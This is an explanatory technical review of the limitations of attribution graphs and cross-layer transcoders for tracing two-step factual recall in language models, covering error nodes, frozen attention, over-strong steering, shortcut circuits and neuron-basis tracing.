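An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. If part of the input to a "Texas" feature comes from an error node, the graph can't show whether that part came from "Dallas", "state" or somewhere else.

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled and randomly capitalized. Haiku refuses, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show how the model recognized the request.

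Rare names could cause the same problem in recall. The CLTs are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Haiku may recall which state a small town is in even though its CLT has no feature for the town. The graph would then show a state feature with no apparent source, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had guessed.

The errors also vary by layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. With ten active features allowed per layer, the CLT left about 5–12% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers, and over 40% in layers 15–19. If intermediate entities such as Texas are represented mostly in the middle layers, as many of Gemma's Texas features are, the transcoder is least accurate in the layers that matter most for tracing two-step recall.

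A better transcoder removes some of the error. Zhuo and colleagues set one budget of 360 active features for the whole model and learned how to divide it among the layers during training. The average unexplained variance was 27.1%, compared with 32.2% for a CLT with 452 active features that used JumpReLU, as Anthropic's do. The new method also gave higher replacement and completeness scores. But in layers 15–19 it improved on the fixed budget by only 1.3–1.6 percentage points, so most of the error there remained.

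### What frozen attention hides

A graph shows what attention carried from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the model attended to "Dallas". If the words "capital" and "state" contribute to the answer mainly by directing attention to "Dallas", the graph omits that contribution.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect something similar happens with their made-up title "The National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt already contains the N of the acronym, and 18L has to continue with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, perhaps because it acts mainly on attention patterns. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that graphs from circuit-tracer also leave out effects on attention patterns.

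#### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Anthropic's answer came four months after the original method. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that an attention head computes for each earlier position before it turns the scores into weights:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position doing the attending (the query), $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position it may attend to (the key), and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for the head. If a sparse autoencoder splits each residual stream into features with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, plus a bias and an error, then multiplying out the score gives one term for every pair of features:

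$$a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right)$$

The researcher can rank these terms and see which feature at "is" combined with which feature at "Dallas" to raise the score.

To see what this adds for recall, suppose a head at "is" gives "Dallas" a score of 3 and gives "state" and "capital" scores of 1 each. Of the 3 for "Dallas", 2 comes from the pairing of an "asks about a place" feature at "is" with a "city" feature at "Dallas".

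| Word | Score | Attention | Score without the pair | Attention without the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 3 | 79% | 1 | 33% |
| "state" | 1 | 11% | 1 | 33% |
| "capital" | 1 | 11% | 1 | 33% |

Without this pair, the head would carry less than half as much from "Dallas" to "is". An ordinary attribution graph would show the edge from "Dallas" at full strength, but not that the edge depends on the feature at "is".

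Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which heads carried each edge. With eight heads per layer, an edge between two transcoder features has nine options at each layer it crosses, one for each head and one for staying in the residual stream, so an edge crossing five layers has 9⁵ = 59,049 possible routes. To avoid this, they put a sparse autoencoder at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. This gives up the linear effects through MLP layers that made transcoders attractive.

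#### Checking a fact without recalling it

None of the published examples is a question like the Dallas one. The closest is a prompt that asks Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red".

Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku was asked whether bananas were a given color, one set of attention heads attended from the color to "banana" if the two matched, and another set did so if they clashed. "Yellow" and "banana" features raised the scores of the first set and lowered those of the second, and "red" had the opposite effect. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the input that these heads used for their scores, Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and compare this with the color in the question, but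 they found no clear evidence that it did.

In this case, at least part of the model's information about bananas acts through attention scores, so a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show that part. The example also suggests that checking a stated fact can use a different mechanism from producing it. A graph for "the capital of Texas is" may therefore not explain how the same model checks the claim "Austin is the capital of Texas".

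In another experiment, Haiku completed "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" if the name Aunt Sally appeared earlier. To prevent this, the researchers had to change the input to roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, heads in later layers compensate. The Dallas interventions also froze attention, so if recall works the same way, they may make a route look more essential than it is, because later heads cannot compensate.

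The method explains a head's score for only one position, but attention depends on how that score compares with all the others. It also does not yet explain the effect of word order, and error nodes still hide parts of the computation. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features drew attention to the right option, but error nodes kept them from tracing how the model had computed those features.

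#### Open versions

A version for an open model, Qwen3-1.7B, appeared in April 2026. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaced the model's attention layers as well as its MLP layers. For attention, the team used Lorsa (Low-Rank Sparse Attention), which He, Wang and colleagues designed to split attention layers into many units that a person can understand one at a time (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, 2026). Such units may be needed because the model can spread one attention behaviour over several heads.

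In the resulting graphs, Lorsa units are nodes alongside transcoder features. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each Lorsa node comes with a list of the feature pairs that made it attend from one position to another. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, illustrate the tool with the Dallas prompt but report no interventions on that graph, so it remains a hypothesis about how "is" comes to attend to "Dallas".

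One could also change the model to make its attention easier to read. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes further training that leaves less than 0.5% of attention connections in use in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Performance on the original training data stayed the same, and circuits needed up to four times fewer heads. The retrained model might recall facts differently from the original, so its circuits are weaker evidence about the original.

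### Steering beyond natural levels

Changes in the model's output are the best evidence from steering, but most of the recall experiments produced these changes by pushing features well outside their normal range, with factors from −4 to 20.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1 and gets an input of 3 from "Texas" and 2 from other sources:

| Strength of "Texas" | Input to "say Austin" | Activation |
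|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −2 | −4 | 0 |

Removing "Texas" would have left the feature with 40% of its activation, but steering "Texas" at −1 turns the feature off completely. Negative steering therefore exaggerates how much "Texas" contributes on the undisturbed prompt.

High positive strengths have a different risk: they amplify stray connections between unrelated features. Suppose a California feature has an activation of 4 and a stray weight of 0.1 to an unrelated feature. It normally adds 0.4 to that feature's input, which is below a threshold of 1. At eight times the strength it adds 3.2, and the unrelated feature fires. The model's answer could then change through a route that it never uses on ordinary text.

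However, stray connections would be unlikely to produce the right capital repeatedly, as the swaps in Haiku did. The strong interventions don't show whether the model uses the same route when features are active at normal strength. Sweeping a feature from zero up to its natural activation on another prompt would be more informative than testing one large value, because an effect that appears only far above that level deserves less weight.

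### Steps that cross-layer transcoders can skip

The "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforced each other in 18L's per-layer graph did not appear in the CLT graph. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that CLT training encourages this kind of omission. They demonstrated it on a model small enough that they could set every weight by hand and know exactly how it worked.

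#### A circuit with a known middle step

The model has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It has to decide whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. It does this with two MLP layers and no attention:

1. The first layer has four neurons that compare the inputs: $e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$, $g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1)$ and $h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If they are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0.
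2. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. Two differences give 2 − 1 = 1, and anything less gives 0.

The second layer depends on the first layer's results and never compares the original inputs. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the model.

Lange and colleagues then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. Another four activated on equal pairs and cancelled the corresponding outputs. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table, and its graph had no path from the intermediate results to the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same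 data kept the middle step. Its features can write only to their own layer, so a second-layer feature had to read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

#### Why training rewards the shortcut

When a CLT feature is already active, writing to another layer adds little to its sparsity penalty. The penalty uses the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Concatenating two vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √2, or about 1.41, while adding their separate lengths would give 2. With $N$ such vectors, the concatenated length is $\sqrt{N}$.

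Suppose that a model identifies Texas at the word "Dallas" and that a later MLP layer at the same word uses this to add information about Austin. A faithful CLT would have a "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" and a "Texas" feature that writes "Austin". A shortcut would have the "Dallas" feature write both. If every activation and decoder vector has size 1 and the constants in the penalty are also 1, the costs are:

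| | Active features | Length of decoder vectors | Penalty, with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas → Austin | 2 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| Dallas → Texas and Austin | 1 | 1.41 | 0.89 |

The shortcut incurs a lower penalty than the faithful version by every measure. It requires each Texan city's feature to store its own copy of "Austin", whereas the faithful version could share one "Texas" feature among all of them. But the penalty depends only on what is active on a given token, so training does not penalize the duplicates as long as the CLT has enough features.

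A CLT can skip steps in this way only within a single token position, because a feature reads only what has already reached its position and writes only there. If the model combines "Texas" with the request for a capital at the word "is", a CLT feature for that step must come after attention has brought both to that position. A "Dallas" feature can absorb later MLP steps at "Dallas", but not the MLP's work at "is". This error is therefore more likely to affect the first hop, and any loose association between Dallas and Austin, than the final selection of the capital.

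Because of this bias, the model may use Texas even if its CLT graph has no "Texas" feature. Haiku's graph does have one, despite a penalty that favours leaving it out. The result casts the most doubt on that graph's direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

#### Signs of the bias in language models

Lange and colleagues also looked for the bias in GPT-2 small. In their CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. When they trained per-layer transcoders in the same way, the number of active features was similar across layers.

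They then made graphs for Gemma-2-2B with a CLT that Hanna and colleagues had trained and with Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. Nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction came from features in layers 0 and 1 in the CLT graphs, while the contribution built up steadily through the model in the per-layer graphs. This may partly explain why Birardi and Paulo, who used a CLT for Gemma, found that the features shared between Dallas and Oakland had most of their influence in layers 0 to 5.

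In one example, the two kinds of graph led to opposite conclusions. Gemma completes a list of verbs in the MIT License, a common software licence, with "sell". The CLT graph looked like pure memorization, with early features for the exact words connected almost directly to the answer. The per-layer graph also had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which the CLT lacked. Weakening these features made the model write "selling", and they worked the same way on a licence the researchers had made up. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how Gemma produces the word, so the CLT could still be right about this prompt.

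The CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base show a milder version of the pattern. When Zhuo and colleagues let training divide the features among the layers, layer 3 had 13.8 active features per token and the last layer had 0.9. They attribute the surplus in early layers to the same advantage, the extra layers that an early feature can write to. But most of layers 10 to 22 also had 12 to 14 active features per token, so this CLT still has many active features in the middle of the model, where a state feature is likely to be.

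#### Replies and possible remedies

In a discussion of the toy model, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs. The lookup table can make such errors. A simple version sums four features of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3) and gives the right answer for all 16 normal inputs. For the unusual input $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, however, it gives 0, while the original model gives 1.

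Lange agreed that tests on new inputs would be useful but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two different circuits can agree on every input. When another reader asked whether a single layer that computes the function correctly should count as faithful, Lange said it should not, because the real circuit has two separate steps. This stricter standard is the relevant one for the Dallas prompt, because the question is how the model reaches "Austin".

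The most direct remedy is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers grows as $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. Lange and colleagues had not tried this when they proposed it. A reader who tried it on Qwen3 saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. Another option is to let a feature write only to the next five or so layers, which would still allow short steps to disappear but would prevent jumps across the whole model.

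Switching to per-layer transcoders avoids this bias but does not guarantee a faithful graph. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, shows that a transcoder can diverge from even a one-layer model. For each number in a list, the model computes the absolute value using one neuron if the number is positive and another if it is negative. An input with ten non-zero numbers therefore activates ten neurons. If that input appears often enough in training, the transcoder can represent it more sparsely with a single feature that has memorized it.

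On general tests of faithfulness, too, neither method is clearly better. Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders and CLTs reproduced the direction of changes about equally well. The per-layer version was more accurate one layer after a change, but in the largest transcoders its errors then grew slightly faster. Per-layer graphs also have longer paths. On a prompt that asks for a country by analogy, the average path had 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the CLT graph.

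Per-layer transcoder graphs are better than cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graphs for finding the middle step of a two-step fact, and Gemma's Texas features did appear in a per-layer graph. CLT graphs explain more of the influence on the output. If a "Texas" group appears in both kinds of graph, and changing it changes the original model's answer, the group is unlikely to be an artifact of either transcoder's training.

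### The same circuit in raw neurons

Tracing the model's own neurons avoids reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They tested this on sentence openings such as "The parents near the car", which the model must continue with "is" or "are". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when every other MLP neuron was held at its average value. These circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features.

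Earlier comparisons had often used the output of an MLP layer, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way to calculate each neuron's contribution also helped. This method freezes attention patterns, normalization divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity, so, like transcoder graphs, it does not show how attention patterns form.

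Ameisen and colleagues reported that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperform neurons. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison kept only neurons with high activations and did not trace the neurons themselves. But they compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, so their work doesn't settle whether neurons can match transcoders.

#### A Texas step in Llama

For two-step recall, Arora and colleagues used 50 questions about state capitals and the chat version of the same model. On the Dallas question, they kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257, from which they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku:

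| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| "state" | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0, 5 |
| "Texas" | 2 | 6, 21 |
| "say a capital" | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| "say Austin" | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

A state step also appears in Llama, a model from a different company, without any transcoder. When the researchers suppressed the two Texas neurons, Llama named the capital of a different state. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state".

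Some neurons fit their group's name poorly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron promotes words that end in "un". The researchers knew the groups from the Haiku study before they sorted the neurons, and they chose 23 out of 257 by hand, so the match is less striking than if they had worked blind. Patel and colleagues' automated procedure was also much worse at grouping Gemma's neurons than at grouping its transcoder features.

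Transcoder features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the CLT got larger. A single "say a capital" feature that works for every state might therefore be harder to find in a bigger transcoder, even if the original model treats all the states alike.

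A single neuron in layer 23 of Llama comes close to this role. It responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions, a much gentler intervention than most of those on transcoder features. This was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of cases.
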